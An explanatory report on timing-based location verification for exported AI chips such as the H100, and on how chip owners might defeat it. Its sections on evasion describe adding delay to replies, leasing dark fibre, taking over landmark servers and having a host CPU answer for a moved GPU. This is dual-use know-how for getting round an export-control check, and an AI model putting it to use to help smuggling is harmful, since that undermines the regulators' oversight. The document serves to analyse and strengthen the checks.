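# Tampering with AI chip location verification, and what the traces of tampering are worth as evidence

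## What is chip location verification, and whom must it withstand?

Location verification means checking where an AI chip is running without relying on its owner's word. An AI chip here means a processor for training and running AI models, such as Nvidia's H100, which the largest data centres install by the tens of thousands. Export-control officials and some chipmakers want to know where these chips are. Most current proposals use timing. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip returns a signed reply, and the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be.

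The demand for chip location verification comes from export law. The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. By 2026 exporters needed a licence to ship them to about 40 countries, and to companies headquartered in China and similar countries, wherever they operated, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). A rule in force since 19 November 2026 adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers the controls, said it added them because of the risk of diversion, according to a law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Diversion means moving a chip to a place or user that its export authorisation does not allow.

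BIS has few ways to track a chip once it has left the exporter. Nvidia sells some chips directly, but many pass through server builders, a few big distributors and then a scattered network of small resellers around the world, according to Avellar and Grunewald's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026). Officials can trace the paperwork, but a dishonest reseller can forge it. Avellar and Grunewald also point to the agency's small budget and outdated technology, and they doubt that the $450 million requested for 2027 would fill the gap. In AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025), Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, said BIS had "no reliable way" to know where chips end up. The same article cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 chips, worth $300 million, reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company over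 six months. Nobody knows how many chips are smuggled in total, and estimates for China in 2024 alone range from tens of thousands to a million.

This is why there is interest in using the chip itself to check its location. A bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would require location checks on exported chips, and Nvidia will require cloud companies outside the US that specialise in AI computing to run its monitoring software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

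### One check, step by step

Much of the later work builds on IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, which Asher Brass and Onni Aarne wrote in 2024 for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. A single check goes like this:

1. A landmark server, meaning a trusted machine at a known place, picks a random number that it has never used before, sends it to the chip and starts a clock.
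2. The chip signs the number with its attestation key, a secret stored inside the chip, and sends the signature back.
3. The server stops the clock and confirms that the signature belongs to the chip in question.
4. The server converts the elapsed time into a maximum distance.

Without the signature, any machine near the landmark could reply while the real chip sat in another country. The number also has to be new and unpredictable. If the server repeated its challenges, the owner could store the old replies on an ordinary computer and ship the chip away. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, require the same of the challenges in their variant, which identifies a chip by its manufacturing quirks instead of a key.

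The distance comes from the speed of light in glass fibre, about 200,000 km per second, or two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. That is 200 km per millisecond. The signal has to go out and come back, so only half of the measured time counts:

maximum distance (km) = 200 × round-trip time (ms) ÷ 2

Each millisecond of round-trip time therefore allows for at most 100 km of distance. An untampered chip is closer than this maximum because cables take detours, routers queue traffic and the chip needs time to compute its signature, all of which add delay.

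In an example that IAPS works through with real network measurements, the nearest landmark is in Osaka and a Japanese company installs a chip in central Tokyo. The one-way time averages 4.665 ms (a round trip of about 9.3 ms), so the chip can be at most 933 km from the landmark. That is more than twice the actual distance of about 400 km, but a circle of that radius around Osaka still does not reach China. If the company then resells the chip to a Chinese firm that runs it in Shanghai, the one-way time rises to 24.24 ms and the maximum distance to 4,848 km, a circle that includes Japan, most of China and much else. The server can no longer rule out that the chip is in China, though the measurement does not show that it is in Shanghai.

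*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) calls round-trip time "one-sided evidence" because a fast reply shows that the chip is near, while a slow one may mean distance, a bad route or an owner deliberately delaying replies. Bad routes can add long delays. IAPS found that the average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 ms, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, even though Bratislava is about nine times as far from Seoul.

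The figure of 200 km per millisecond is also an assumption about how the signal travelled. Radio and laser links can approach the vacuum speed, 300 km per millisecond, and a cautious regulator could use that figure instead. No owner could then beat the limit, but honest owners would find it harder to prove where their chips are. The Tokyo chip's circle would grow to about 1,400 km and reach the Chinese coast. After some experiments with real timings, IAPS guessed that this stricter rule might fail to clear honest owners' chips in more than half of cases.

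With several landmarks, the server draws a circle around each one, and the chip must lie where the circles overlap. Precision depends mostly on how close the landmarks are. The tests in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates* located one rented chip to within 79 km in a region dense with landmarks, but another, whose nearest honest landmark was farther away, only to within 298 km. The network need not be expensive. IAPS thought a few dozen landmarks would be enough for export control, at under $1 million for set-up and several years of running. Avellar and Grunewald estimate more, at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers plus up to $1 million for the chip's firmware. Even that is small next to a chipmaker's profits.

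### Why not use GPS or an internet address?

GPS can fix a position to within a few metres, far more precisely than a circle of several hundred kilometres. But a GPS receiver works out its own position from satellite signals and reports the result, so anyone who can feed it false signals can choose what it reports. Civilian GPS signals are not encrypted. In 2013 a team from the University of Texas at Austin steered a yacht off course without its instruments detecting anything wrong, and in 2018 Zeng and colleagues built a GPS spoofer for about $200. IAPS cites both as reasons not to rely on GPS. Spoofing would be easier for a chip owner than it was for the Texas team, because the receiver would be in the owner's own building.

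Satellite positioning is also hard to use in data centres, because the signals often fail to get through the walls and the chips sit in metal racks amid radio interference. Newer services may be harder to fake. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) mentions Europe's Galileo, which can authenticate its navigation messages. But owners would probably have to install antennas. An attacker could also still record genuine signals and replay them, so the chip might need a secure clock nearby.

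Internet addresses are even weaker evidence of location. An owner can send traffic through a relay in a permitted country, and databases that match addresses to places will then return the relay's location. Methods that detect nearby Wi-Fi networks or mobile masts have a similar flaw, and IAPS cites a demonstration that defeated one such method for less than $120. O'Gara and colleagues would keep address records and route traces as a cross-check on timing. That seems about right, because these records can expose a careless owner and cost almost nothing to collect.

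In a timing check, a landmark outside the owner's premises measures the delay, so the owner can influence the delay but cannot simply declare a position.

### "At site X" and "not in country Y"

The term "location verification" covers two quite different claims, that a chip is at a particular site and that it is not in a particular country.

To support the claim "this chip is at site X", a regulator needs a record of where the chip should be, usually in a chip registry that lists each chip's identity, owner and declared location. The regulator also needs a measurement precise enough to rule out the other places where the chip might plausibly be. If the measured area includes X and some of those other places, the measurement shows only that the chip could be at X. To support the claim "this chip is not in country Y", the regulator doesn't need to know where the chip is, as long as no part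 of the measured area falls inside Y.

How hard the second claim is to prove depends on how far away the nearest restricted country is. By the formula, a landmark in Seoul can rule out Qingdao, roughly 600 km away, with any reply faster than 6 ms. A landmark in Gdańsk can rule out the Russian city of Kaliningrad, about 100 km away, only with a reply in under 1 ms, including the time the chip takes to sign it. In most of Western Europe or South America, the nearest restricted country is so far away that even a slow reply is enough. IAPS therefore suggests a handful of landmarks for each of those regions, and one per major city or subregion in East Asia and Eastern Europe.

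IAPS recommends starting with the narrower claim, because it calls for simpler calculations and gives an owner fewer ways to cheat. However, if a licence names a data centre in Singapore, moving the chip 300 km to Kuala Lumpur could breach the licence while "not in China" stays true. Neither claim covers remote use, so a chip in Malaysia that a Chinese customer uses all day would pass both checks. The November 2026 rule exists largely because companies can get round the restrictions by renting computing power from data centres in third countries, as BIS (2026) noted when it announced the rule.

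Both claims also need a reply, and a chip cannot reply until someone has installed it, switched it on and connected it to a network. Avellar and Grunewald therefore warn that the method offers little visibility during shipping and storage and would not detect diversion in transit. A landmark gets no reply from a crated chip, whether the crate is in a Singapore warehouse or on its way to Shenzhen. A deadline for the first reply after export would shorten the period without replies but not eliminate it, and the problem can return whenever an owner takes a chip out of service or resells it. Some AI developers also cut their data centres off from the internet for security, so lawful chips there would not reply either.

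Other methods have to cover the gap, including paper records such as bills of lading and warehouse logs. Avellar and Grunewald also discuss random return requests, in which BIS would name a serial number and give the owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship that chip to a nearby US embassy or similar office. This would work on a chip that has never been plugged in.

### Whom must the check withstand?

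How secure location verification has to be depends on who is trying to defeat it. The standard classification comes from *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers for the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS). The report uses "adversary" in the computer-security sense, to mean anyone who tries to get round a mechanism, including an otherwise ordinary company that wants to avoid a regulation. It distinguishes three settings by how much attackers will spend and how much they mind being caught. IAPS applied the same scheme to location checks and added the examples and levels of protection below.

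| Setting | What attackers will spend | How they feel about discovery | Examples | Protection needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimally adversarial | Little | Very averse | US technology companies | Basic security |
| Covertly adversarial | Substantial sums | Still want to avoid it | International shell companies; firms with suspicious ties to hostile governments | Exceptionally secure software or hardware |
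| Openly adversarial | Very large sums | Indifferent | Rogue states and their intelligence agencies | Provably secure software or hardware |

The column on discovery matters as much as the one on money. A check that sometimes catches cheats can deter a company that could lose its reputation and a supply contract. Against a state that does not care about being caught, the check has to make cheating fail or at least make it expensive.

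The scheme treats wealthier adversaries as less worried about detection, but smugglers can have little money and still not worry about it. A shell company set up for a single resale may have very little money, yet its owners may not mind a flag that appears after they have been paid and have closed it down. IAPS puts shell companies in the covert class, which fits those that are meant to keep buying better than those set up for one resale.

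In all three settings the suspect also has physical possession of the chip. Commercial chip security mostly assumes the opposite, that the owner is the one who needs protecting, and CNAS cautions that makers do not typically design these features to stop a well-resourced attacker with the hardware on a workbench. Engineers describe the possible defences with a few terms that sound alike. O'Gara and colleagues define them roughly as follows:

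- Tamper-resistant hardware raises the cost of interference beyond what some attackers can afford, though not all of them.
- Tamper-evident hardware does not prevent interference, but an inspector can quickly and cheaply see that it has happened.
- Tamper-responding hardware reacts when it detects interference, for example by erasing its keys. (O'Gara and colleagues write "tamper-respondent".)

They reserve "tamper-proof" for hardware that no relevant attacker could breach with the skill and money available.

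Tamper evidence is worth little unless someone inspects the chip and the owner fears what the inspection will find. CNAS regards it as a promising near-term step and thinks it could be enough where occasional physical inspections are possible, a condition that fits the minimal and covert settings far better than the open one. Tamper response, by contrast, needs no inspector. If it works, an attacker who opens the chip to steal its key destroys the key and cannot use it to forge replies from somewhere else. However, the chip may still be able to train models without the key. To deal with owners who refuse verification, CNAS proposes an operating licence, a digital key that the manufacturer or a regulator would renew periodically and without which the chip would stop working.

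## Can a chip's owner fake the timing of its replies?

An owner can easily make a chip's reply arrive late, for instance by holding it in a network device for a few milliseconds. Making it arrive early is much harder, because the chip has to sign a new random number, which rules out preparing the answer in advance, and no signal travels faster than light. The owner can at most speed up the reply by replacing a slow route with a faster one.

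Without the chip's signature, its owner could make replies seem faster than they were. Ordinary internet tools measure delay with pings, short messages that the receiving computer sends straight back, and nothing in a ping protects the reply from alteration. Abdou, Matrawy and van Oorschot (2017), in *Accurate Manipulation of Delay-based Internet Geolocation*, showed that whoever controls the receiving computer can make these delays look shorter as well as longer. In some of their tests, a computer appeared within 100 km of a place the attacker had chosen when it was more than 15,000 km away. Signed challenges prevent this. Sheng, Sevani and colleagues (2024), in *BFT-PoLoc*, a system for locating computers whose owners do not trust one another, point out that a computer that must sign each challenge cannot answer before the challenge arrives. An owner who had copied the chip's key could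 have another machine sign near the landmark, but as long as the key stays in the chip, the owner can change only the delay.

### Delaying every reply

When an owner delays every reply by the same amount, every landmark calculates a larger maximum distance, so the chip could be anywhere in a larger area. Suppose an owner registers a chip in Gdańsk and runs it in Kaliningrad, about 100 km away. Three extra milliseconds of round-trip time add 300 km to the radius of each circle, and the area easily covers both cities.

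Whether extra delay helps the owner depends on the regulator's rule. If the regulator accepts any chip whose declared site lies inside the measured area, delay makes the chip more likely to pass, because it enlarges the area. Some academic designs use this rule, including the one in Gondree and Peterson's *Geolocation of data in the cloud* (2013), which checks whether a storage company keeps its customers' data where it promised. According to IAPS, the paper does not count added delay as an attack, since the promised location still falls inside the area. This rule is too lenient for export control, because the Kaliningrad chip would pass as a Gdańsk chip.

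IAPS instead proposes that the regulator set a time limit so short that no reply from restricted territory could meet it. Any slower reply fails to clear the chip, whatever the reason for the delay, so adding delay can only turn a pass into a fail. The owner can still hide the chip's location by always answering late, much as they could by unplugging it.

Relaying replies through another server also adds delay. A virtual private network (VPN) changes the internet address that a website receives, but the challenge still has to reach the computer that holds the key. Sheng and colleagues tested eight computers in Europe and South America whose claimed location was the United States, with and without a VPN server there to relay their traffic. For each computer they calculated an "uncertainty", the greatest possible distance between its claimed and true positions, given the timings. Without a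 VPN, the lowest uncertainty was about 5,000 km. With a VPN, it rose to more than 9,000 km in the worst case because the detour through the server took extra time.

Even under a lax rule, an owner can enlarge the area where a chip might be only so much before the result looks odd. Making a chip in South Africa look as if it might be in Canada would take so much added delay that the measurement would barely narrow down the chip's location, which IAPS expects a regulator to find highly suspicious.

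### Delaying replies to chosen landmarks

An owner can also try to shift the apparent location by delaying some replies more than others. This takes more knowledge, since the owner has to know where the landmarks are and make the delays to all of them fit the same false location.

Gill, Ganjali and colleagues (2010), in *Dude, where's that IP?*, measured how well faking reply times works. They fed real delays between 50 machines on PlanetLab, a research network, into a simulation of a standard location method. Each machine in turn acted as the attacker, with the other 49 as landmarks, and tried to appear at 50 false locations, 40 of them in the United States, for 2,500 attempts in total. The attackers knew where every landmark was.

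The attackers shifted the apparent location to within 45 degrees of the intended direction in 74% of attempts, but they usually missed the target by a long way. For moves within North America, the median miss was 1,143 km, or 671 km if the attacker also knew exactly how each landmark converted delay into distance. They missed because an attacker can add delay to seem farther from a landmark but cannot remove delay to seem nearer, so the apparent location stops short of a target that is closer to a landmark than the machine is. For the same reason, attackers could not make a machine outside the region containing the landmarks appear to be inside it. Gill and colleagues advise anyone who wants to keep impostors out of a region to put landmarks there.

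Adding delay also enlarges the measured area, which makes large moves conspicuous. Gill and colleagues discarded any result with an area above 1,000,000 km², about the size of Texas and California combined. Only 36% of all attempts stayed below that limit, compared with 74% of attempts to move less than 1,000 km. IAPS cites the 74% as the chance that a shift of up to 1,000 km avoids detection, but it counts every attempt whose area was small enough to keep, and many of those attackers will still have missed their target. But a short move may be enough for a smuggler near a border. The three Canadian machines in the experiment appeared to be in the United States in 65% of attempts, and in 89% when they knew the landmarks' conversion.

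Abdou and colleagues disputed the more reassuring part of this in 2017, finding that attackers could control which country they appeared to be in and that detecting the attack was not trivial. Some of that control came from unsigned pings, which a chip check would not use. But even attackers who could only add delay did almost twice as well as Gill's once they modelled internet traffic more carefully.

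The method that Gill and colleagues simulated reports the centre of the measured area as the chip's location. Selective delay can shift that centre, but it can't push the true location out of the area, because delay can only enlarge each circle. More importantly for a regulator, this means that selective delay can't defeat a check on whether any part of the area lies in a restricted country. If a chip is in Shanghai, the measured area will include part of China however the owner spreads the delay.

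Confirming that a chip is at a declared site is harder. *CPV* (Abdou, Matrawy and van Oorschot, 2015) describes a method that places three trusted servers in a triangle around a client's claimed position, measures the delays between all four parties and treats the delays as distances. The client forms a triangle with each pair of servers. The areas of these three triangles add up to the area of the servers' triangle if the client is inside it, and to more if the client is outside.

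Three servers at the corners of a right-angled triangle with short sides of 400 km and 300 km enclose an area of 60,000 km². A client inside the triangle, 100 km from each short side, forms a smaller triangle with each pair of servers. The areas of these three triangles are 20,000, 15,000 and 25,000 km², which add up to 60,000 km². If the client is instead outside, at the fourth corner of the 400-by-300 km rectangle, each of the three triangles has an area of 60,000 km², for a total of 180,000 km².

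Abdou and colleagues prove that an outsider cannot pass the area check by adding delay. Every point inside the triangle has a smaller combined distance to at least one pair of servers than the outsider does. To look like an insider, the outsider would therefore have to shorten at least one combined delay, but they can only lengthen delays.

In tests on PlanetLab, CPV rejected 1,749 of 1,803 false claims (97%) from machines more than 200 km from their claimed locations. When the machines with true claims were well inside their triangles, CPV wrongly rejected about 2% of them and wrongly accepted about 1% of machines with false claims. When the test included machines with true claims near the edges, wrong rejections rose to 21% with the same number of measurements. The triangles were also large. The smallest had about the same area as a circle of 400 km radius, so CPV could confirm only that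 a machine was in the same part of the country as its claimed site.

### Faster routes

A chip's owner can speed up its traffic to some extent, although CPV's proof assumes that nobody can. Traffic on the public internet queues at routers and takes detours. An owner can avoid most of the queues and some of the detours by leasing dark fibre (optical fibre that carries only the lessee's traffic) from a hidden site towards a landmark. IAPS doubts that a well-funded owner would have much trouble leasing a line.

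The academic literature mostly ignores this possibility. In a passage that IAPS quotes, Gondree and Peterson say that delay-based location assumes that remote sites have no private network much better than the internet, and concede that "providers renting dark fiber may undermine such an assumption". IAPS found no published estimate of how much time an attacker could save.

How much the saving matters depends on how the regulator converts time into distance. If the regulator uses the full speed of light in glass, 200 km per millisecond, a private glass fibre cannot make the chip look closer than it is. That conversion already assumes a perfectly straight, empty fibre, which a real leased line can at best approach.

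But a regulator has good reason to prefer a less strict conversion. Sheng and colleagues have each landmark time its connections to servers at known positions and record the greatest distance seen for each delay. The resulting curve reflects normal internet speeds, which are well below the physical limit. In their US tests with 450 landmarks, the check could place about 95% of honest computers within 1,000 km of their declared position using this curve, compared with about 67% using the physical limit.

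The drawback is that an owner could exploit dark fibre, meaning a private optical line. In the test data, a round trip of 30 ms corresponded to distances from about 400 km to 1,500 km. In a straight glass fibre, a signal could travel 3,000 km and back in that time. An owner with a very good private line could therefore be well over 1,500 km away and still appear to be within that distance. The tests don't show how often this would work, since none of the dishonest computers in them used a private line.

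### A landmark in Osaka and a chip in Shanghai

The example of a landmark in Osaka, with one chip in Tokyo and another in Shanghai, also shows how a fast route could affect a test with a fixed cut-off. (IAPS's distance calculations print the multiplier as 200,000, the speed in km per second, instead of 200 km per millisecond, but the results are right.) Suppose the regulator accepts any one-way time up to 5 ms, just enough for the Tokyo chip at 4.665 ms.

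Shanghai is about 1,365 km from Osaka in a straight line. The best possible one-way times from there are

in glass fibre: 1,365 ÷ 200 ≈ 6.8 ms

at the speed of light in a vacuum: 1,365 ÷ 300 ≈ 4.6 ms

| Chip and route | One-way time to Osaka | Apparent maximum distance | Passes at 5 ms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo, public internet | 4.665 ms | 933 km | Yes |
| Shanghai, public internet | 24.24 ms | 4,848 km | No |
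| Shanghai, perfectly straight glass fibre | 6.8 ms | 1,365 km | No |
| Shanghai, perfect link at vacuum speed | 4.6 ms | 910 km | Yes, barely |

Dark fibre could in theory cut the Shanghai time by more than two-thirds, and the chip would still fail. No amount of money spent on ordinary fibre changes that. (To exclude all of China the limit would have to be slightly lower, because the eastern end of Jilin province, where China meets North Korea and Russia, is only about 960 km from Osaka.)

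A link at vacuum speed could pass, but it would leave only about 0.45 ms each way for everything else, including bends in the route, the equipment at both ends and the chip's signing time. Each kilometre of ordinary glass adds 1/600 of a millisecond compared with air, so about 270 km of glass would use up the whole margin even if the equipment added no delay. A satellite wouldn't help much, because a signal relayed by a single satellite 500 km up, midway between the two cities, would need about 5.8 ms before counting any equipment delay. A chain of radio links would have to cross the East China Sea in an almost straight line. Hollow-core fibre, which carries light through air or a vacuum instead of glass, is nearly as fast as radio, but it would have to follow the same line almost the whole way. IAPS thinks such methods would take far more effort than dark fibre and may not work at all, because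 switching between fibre and radio or laser adds delay.

A cautious regulator could rule them out anyway by setting the limit at 4.5 ms, but the honest chip in Tokyo, which averages 4.665 ms, would then fail too. A better solution is to add a landmark in Tokyo, which IAPS deliberately left out of its example. Shanghai is about 1,760 km from Tokyo, so a signal at vacuum speed would need 5.9 ms, and a chip in the same city as the landmark should easily reply faster than that.

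IAPS also suggests checking the route, using tools that list the routers a message passes through or asking internet providers which way the traffic came. That may expose a careless owner, but Gill and colleagues found that location methods using route information did worse against a capable attacker than methods using delay alone. Someone who runs a large network can make up routers inside it, and with three or more connections to the internet in different places, they could in theory appear to be anywhere. A regulator can treat a strange route as a reason to look closer, but should not let a normal-looking route override the timing evidence.

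### Honest chips that fail

A strict cut-off rejects chips whose location was reported truthfully, because the public internet is often much slower than light in glass. IAPS traced a message from Moscow to New York that went through St Petersburg, Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki, travelling 11,050 km between cities about 7,500 km apart. The round trip of about 356 ms between Seoul and Shanghai is an extreme case. By the formula, a chip with that round-trip time could be up to 35,600 km away, but no two points on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart, so the reply to a landmark in Seoul would give no information about where the chip was.

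Slow routes like these lie behind IAPS's rough guess that a vacuum-speed rule might fail more than half of honest chips. The measurements by Sheng and colleagues are more systematic, though they used a more forgiving conversion. They tried to tell 450 honest computers in the United States from 206 that were really in Canada, Mexico, Cuba or Puerto Rico and falsely claimed a US position. A computer passed if its uncertainty was below 1,000 km. None of the false claimants passed. How many honest computers failed depended on the number of landmarks:

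- 20% with 22 landmarks
- 15% with 37
- 5% with 450

Raising the threshold to 1,500 km reduced the failures with 450 landmarks to 2%, but about a tenth of the false claimants then passed. These numbers are probably optimistic for chip verification, because the false claimants did nothing to speed up their traffic and IAPS has in mind only a few dozen landmarks for the whole world. The results also leave out the time that signing takes, because the 450 honest computers could not run the signing program and answered ordinary pings instead.

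Taking the fastest of several measurements removes some of the error, because congestion can only add delay. Sheng and colleagues use the fastest of 20. A later design proposal from IAPS adopts this method and would flag a chip only if it kept failing over hours or days. It also recommends placing landmarks in data centres with direct connections to the internet providers that chip owners use. Repeating the measurement doesn't help if the route is always poor. In the tests by Sheng and colleagues, some honest computers had such poor connections to neighbouring networks that even 450 landmarks were not enough to confirm their locations.

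The same proposal reports that location methods have achieved accuracy within 100 km in Europe and "similar precision" in the United States, citing Sheng and colleagues. But in Sheng and colleagues' own results, only about 45% of honest computers had an uncertainty below 100 km, even with all 450 landmarks.

### Why borders stay difficult

Near a border, a regulator has little room to set a time limit that rules out chips in restricted territory but still lets honest chips pass. The limit has to be shorter than the fastest possible round trip between the landmark and restricted territory. For the landmark in Gdańsk, that is 1 ms over fibre, or about 0.67 ms if the regulator also wants to rule out radio, which is faster. An honest chip 20 km from the landmark needs at least 0.2 ms for the fibre alone. That leaves at most 0.8 ms, or 0.47 ms under the stricter limit, for detours, routers and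 signing, and many honest chips may need more.

If the regulator relaxes the limit to 2 ms so that they pass, a straight private line from Kaliningrad meets it with a millisecond to spare. Dark fibre could therefore be enough for an owner there, although it was useless to the owner in Shanghai. An owner with a good public connection might not need it.

CPV is also less reliable in these places. If a triangle crosses the border, CPV would accept a chip in the part that is restricted territory. Abdou and colleagues suggest using several triangles whose shared area lies wholly on the permitted side, and accepting the chip only if CPV places it inside all of them. But a site right on the border will be close to the edge of any triangle that stays on the permitted side, and CPV makes far more mistakes near the edges. Some sites may not fit into any triangle.

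More landmarks help because the chip is more likely to be close to one, which leaves more of the time limit for other delays. IAPS's design proposal calls for particularly dense coverage between Taiwan and China and between South and North Korea. It also suggests authenticated satellite positioning as a supplement for data centres near borders. An inspector could also visit the few sites that timing can't clear. That seems reasonable for a large data centre, though it gets expensive if chips are scattered over many small ones.

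### Taking over a landmark

This section has so far assumed that the landmarks report times accurately. An owner who controls a landmark doesn't need a faster route, because the landmark can report a shorter time. Gaining control takes a break-in, either over the network or at the server's building, so a state is more likely to do it than a reseller. IAPS warns particularly about landmarks inside a hostile country, whose security services could get access to the machines. Landmarks there would help to locate a smuggled chip, but they aren't needed to show that a chip is outside the country, since landmarks near the chip can do that.

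Jiang, Meng and colleagues (2021) designed *ReliableBox* to check where cloud companies keep backups. According to IAPS, they found that an attacker who manipulated a third of the landmarks could shift the calculated location by about 700 km, more than the distance from Seoul to Qingdao.

BFT-PoLoc tries to tolerate some dishonest landmarks. Its name plays on "Byzantine fault tolerance", a system's ability to work correctly even when some of its members are dishonest. Normally the chip must be where all the circles overlap, so one false, very small circle can exclude the true position. Sheng and colleagues instead decide beforehand how many dishonest landmarks to allow for. With ten landmarks and an allowance of three, they keep every place covered by at least seven circles. This area includes the true position as long as no more than three landmarks are dishonest.

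As a result, the area gets larger and more honest computers fail. With 450 landmarks, the system could tolerate 2% of them being dishonest at an error rate of 12%, compared with 5% when all were honest. Sheng and colleagues think it might tolerate up to 10% dishonest landmarks if it ignored the directions with the greatest uncertainty, but an owner in one of those directions could exploit this.

Two per cent of 450 landmarks is nine, but two per cent of the few dozen that IAPS proposes is less than one. Near a restricted country, very few landmarks may be close enough to clear a given chip. In the Osaka example, a single server is enough to clear a chip, so whoever controls it can clear any chip in Shanghai, even if the rest of the network is honest. A regulator could require matching results from two or three nearby landmarks, run by different companies, before clearing a chip. That would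 make the network more expensive, but servers are cheap compared with the chips. IAPS also suggests running the landmark software in secure enclaves, protected parts of a processor that let an outsider verify which program they are running.

An owner might instead impersonate a landmark to the chip. This achieves little if the real landmark times the replies and decides whether the chip is in a permitted place. A false landmark can get the chip to sign any number, but a real landmark will send a different number and so won't accept that signature. Impersonation becomes serious if the chip makes the decision itself, for example to shut itself down outside permitted places. A false landmark next to the chip could then make the chip's own check show that it had not moved. In IAPS's design, the chip and the landmark prove their identities to each other with signed certificates, so the impostor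 would first have to steal a landmark's key.

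## Can another machine answer in the chip's place?

A landmark measures the distance to whatever machine answers its challenge. If a cheap computer in Tokyo can give a valid answer for a chip that has moved to Shanghai, the landmark accurately measures the distance to the wrong machine. The timing check works only if no other machine can sign for the chip and the chip signs while the landmark is timing the exchange.

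### How a GPU proves its identity

Nvidia's recent data-centre GPUs can already sign a random number for a remote party. This ability is part of "confidential computing", a set of protections that let customers process data on rented machines without the operator seeing it. Nvidia publishes few details, so *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs how it works on the H100 from intercepted messages, open-source drivers and patents.

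During manufacture, Nvidia burns a secret called the device identity key into fuses on the GPU. Each chip has a different key, which nobody can change afterwards. As far as Gu and colleagues could tell, only one small security processor inside the GPU can read it. Each time the GPU starts, it combines this secret with measurements of its firmware to produce the attestation key, which signs its replies. A remote party, the verifier, then checks the GPU in four steps:

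1. The verifier collects five certificates, which are signed statements that a key is genuine. They form a chain from the attestation key through the device identity key to Nvidia's root certificate. The verifier uses its own copy of the root certificate, in case someone has doctored the driver that supplies it.
2. The verifier checks the signatures and asks an Nvidia online service whether Nvidia has revoked any of the certificates.
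3. The GPU produces a report that includes the verifier's random number and signs it with the attestation key, as *EnclaveX* (2026) describes.
4. The verifier compares the firmware measurements in the report with Nvidia's reference values.

The certificates show that Nvidia made the chip, and the random number shows that the report is new. A landmark could check the certificates before it starts timing, so that the timed exchange includes only the signature on its random number.

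The attestation key depends on the firmware, so a thief who stole only that key should be unable to use it once the regulator refused replies from the old firmware. A thief with the device identity key could keep certifying new attestation keys. Nvidia could revoke the certificates in either case, but only if somebody noticed the theft.

### Why the host must only pass messages on

A GPU usually has no internet connection of its own. It sits in a server whose main processor, the host CPU, runs the network software, so every challenge and reply passes through a machine the owner controls. In IAPS's design proposal, the CPU may only relay messages the GPU has signed. If the CPU had a copy of the GPU's key, the owner could leave the server in Tokyo to answer challenges and ship the GPU to Shanghai. IAPS notes that newer products with the CPU and GPU built together offer some protection, because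 the two cannot be far apart.

A host that cannot sign can still fake the GPU's location if the GPU signs only before the timing starts. Suppose the GPU signs once to open a secure connection, and the landmark then times a series of short messages over that connection. The CPU holds the connection's temporary keys, so it can answer these messages without the GPU. The GPU could be anywhere, since nobody timed its signature. To prevent this, the GPU must sign each timed reply. IAPS's proposal has the landmark open a secure connection and then send about 20 timed pings, but it does not say whether the GPU must sign each reply.

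In the earlier example of a landmark in Osaka, suppose the host stays in Tokyo and its GPU goes to Shanghai. The host's own replies take about 9.3 ms round trip, within the limit of 10 ms (5 ms each way). If every reply needs a new signature from the GPU, the challenge also has to travel the 1,760 km from Tokyo to Shanghai, and the signature has to travel back. Even a perfectly straight glass fibre would add 17.6 ms, for a total of 26.9 ms, and the chip would fail. A straight link at the speed of light in a vacuum would reduce the total only to about 21 ms.

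### How long does signing take?

The round-trip time the landmark measures also includes the time the chip takes to sign. The regulator could subtract the signing time if it were the same for every chip. If signing times vary and the regulator allows for the slower ones, the owner benefits, because each extra millisecond allowed in the round trip lets a chip pass from 100 km farther away.

*ExclaveFL* (2024), a paper on verifying how several parties trained a shared model, gives timings for server CPUs. Creating and signing a report took 4 ms on average with a virtual security module, and fetching one from AMD's built-in security processor took less than 7 ms. GPUs may be faster or slower, but a few milliseconds would matter because the honest chip in Tokyo has only about 0.7 ms to spare. It would fail if the regulator made no allowance for signing.

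Suppose the regulator deducts 7 ms from every reply, and an owner's chip signs in 4 ms. The owner gains 3 ms, or 300 km, which is more than twice the distance from Gdańsk to Kaliningrad. The Shanghai chip misses the limit by about 3.7 ms even over a perfect straight fibre, so a 3 ms gain would not be enough for it to pass, but over such a fibre a 4 ms gain would be.

A safer rule is to deduct only the shortest time any chip of that model could take to sign, even if its owner has sped it up. Chips that sign more slowly would then look farther away than they are, so honest owners would need closer landmarks.

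### Keeping the slow work outside the timed exchange

Cryptographers have studied a similar problem for decades, mostly with contactless cards and door locks in mind. In 1987 Desmedt, Bengio and Goutier showed how to defeat an identification protocol by relaying messages between a genuine device and a distant verifier, as *Distance-bounding facing both mafia and distance frauds* (2014) recounts. Stefan Brands and David Chaum proposed timing the replies in 1993. Their distance-bounding protocol puts an upper limit on how far away a device can be, and it keeps signing out of the timed part:

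1. The device picks a string of secret random bits and sends the verifier a commitment, which fixes the bits without revealing them.
2. The verifier sends its own random bits one at a time. The device immediately answers each with a bit that depends on both the verifier's bit and its own secret bit, and the verifier times every answer.
3. The device reveals its secret bits and signs a record of the whole exchange.

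A device that answers before the verifier's bit arrives has to guess that bit. It has an even chance of being right each time, so the chance of guessing 20 bits correctly in a row is about one in a million. Combining two bits takes almost no time, and the device signs after the clock has stopped, so variation in signing time no longer affects the measurement.

For an AI chip, the GPU itself would have to do the fast step, because a host that had the secret bits could answer from Tokyo while the GPU stayed in Shanghai and signed the record later. The attestation procedure that Gu and colleagues describe has no fast step, so a chipmaker would have to add one.

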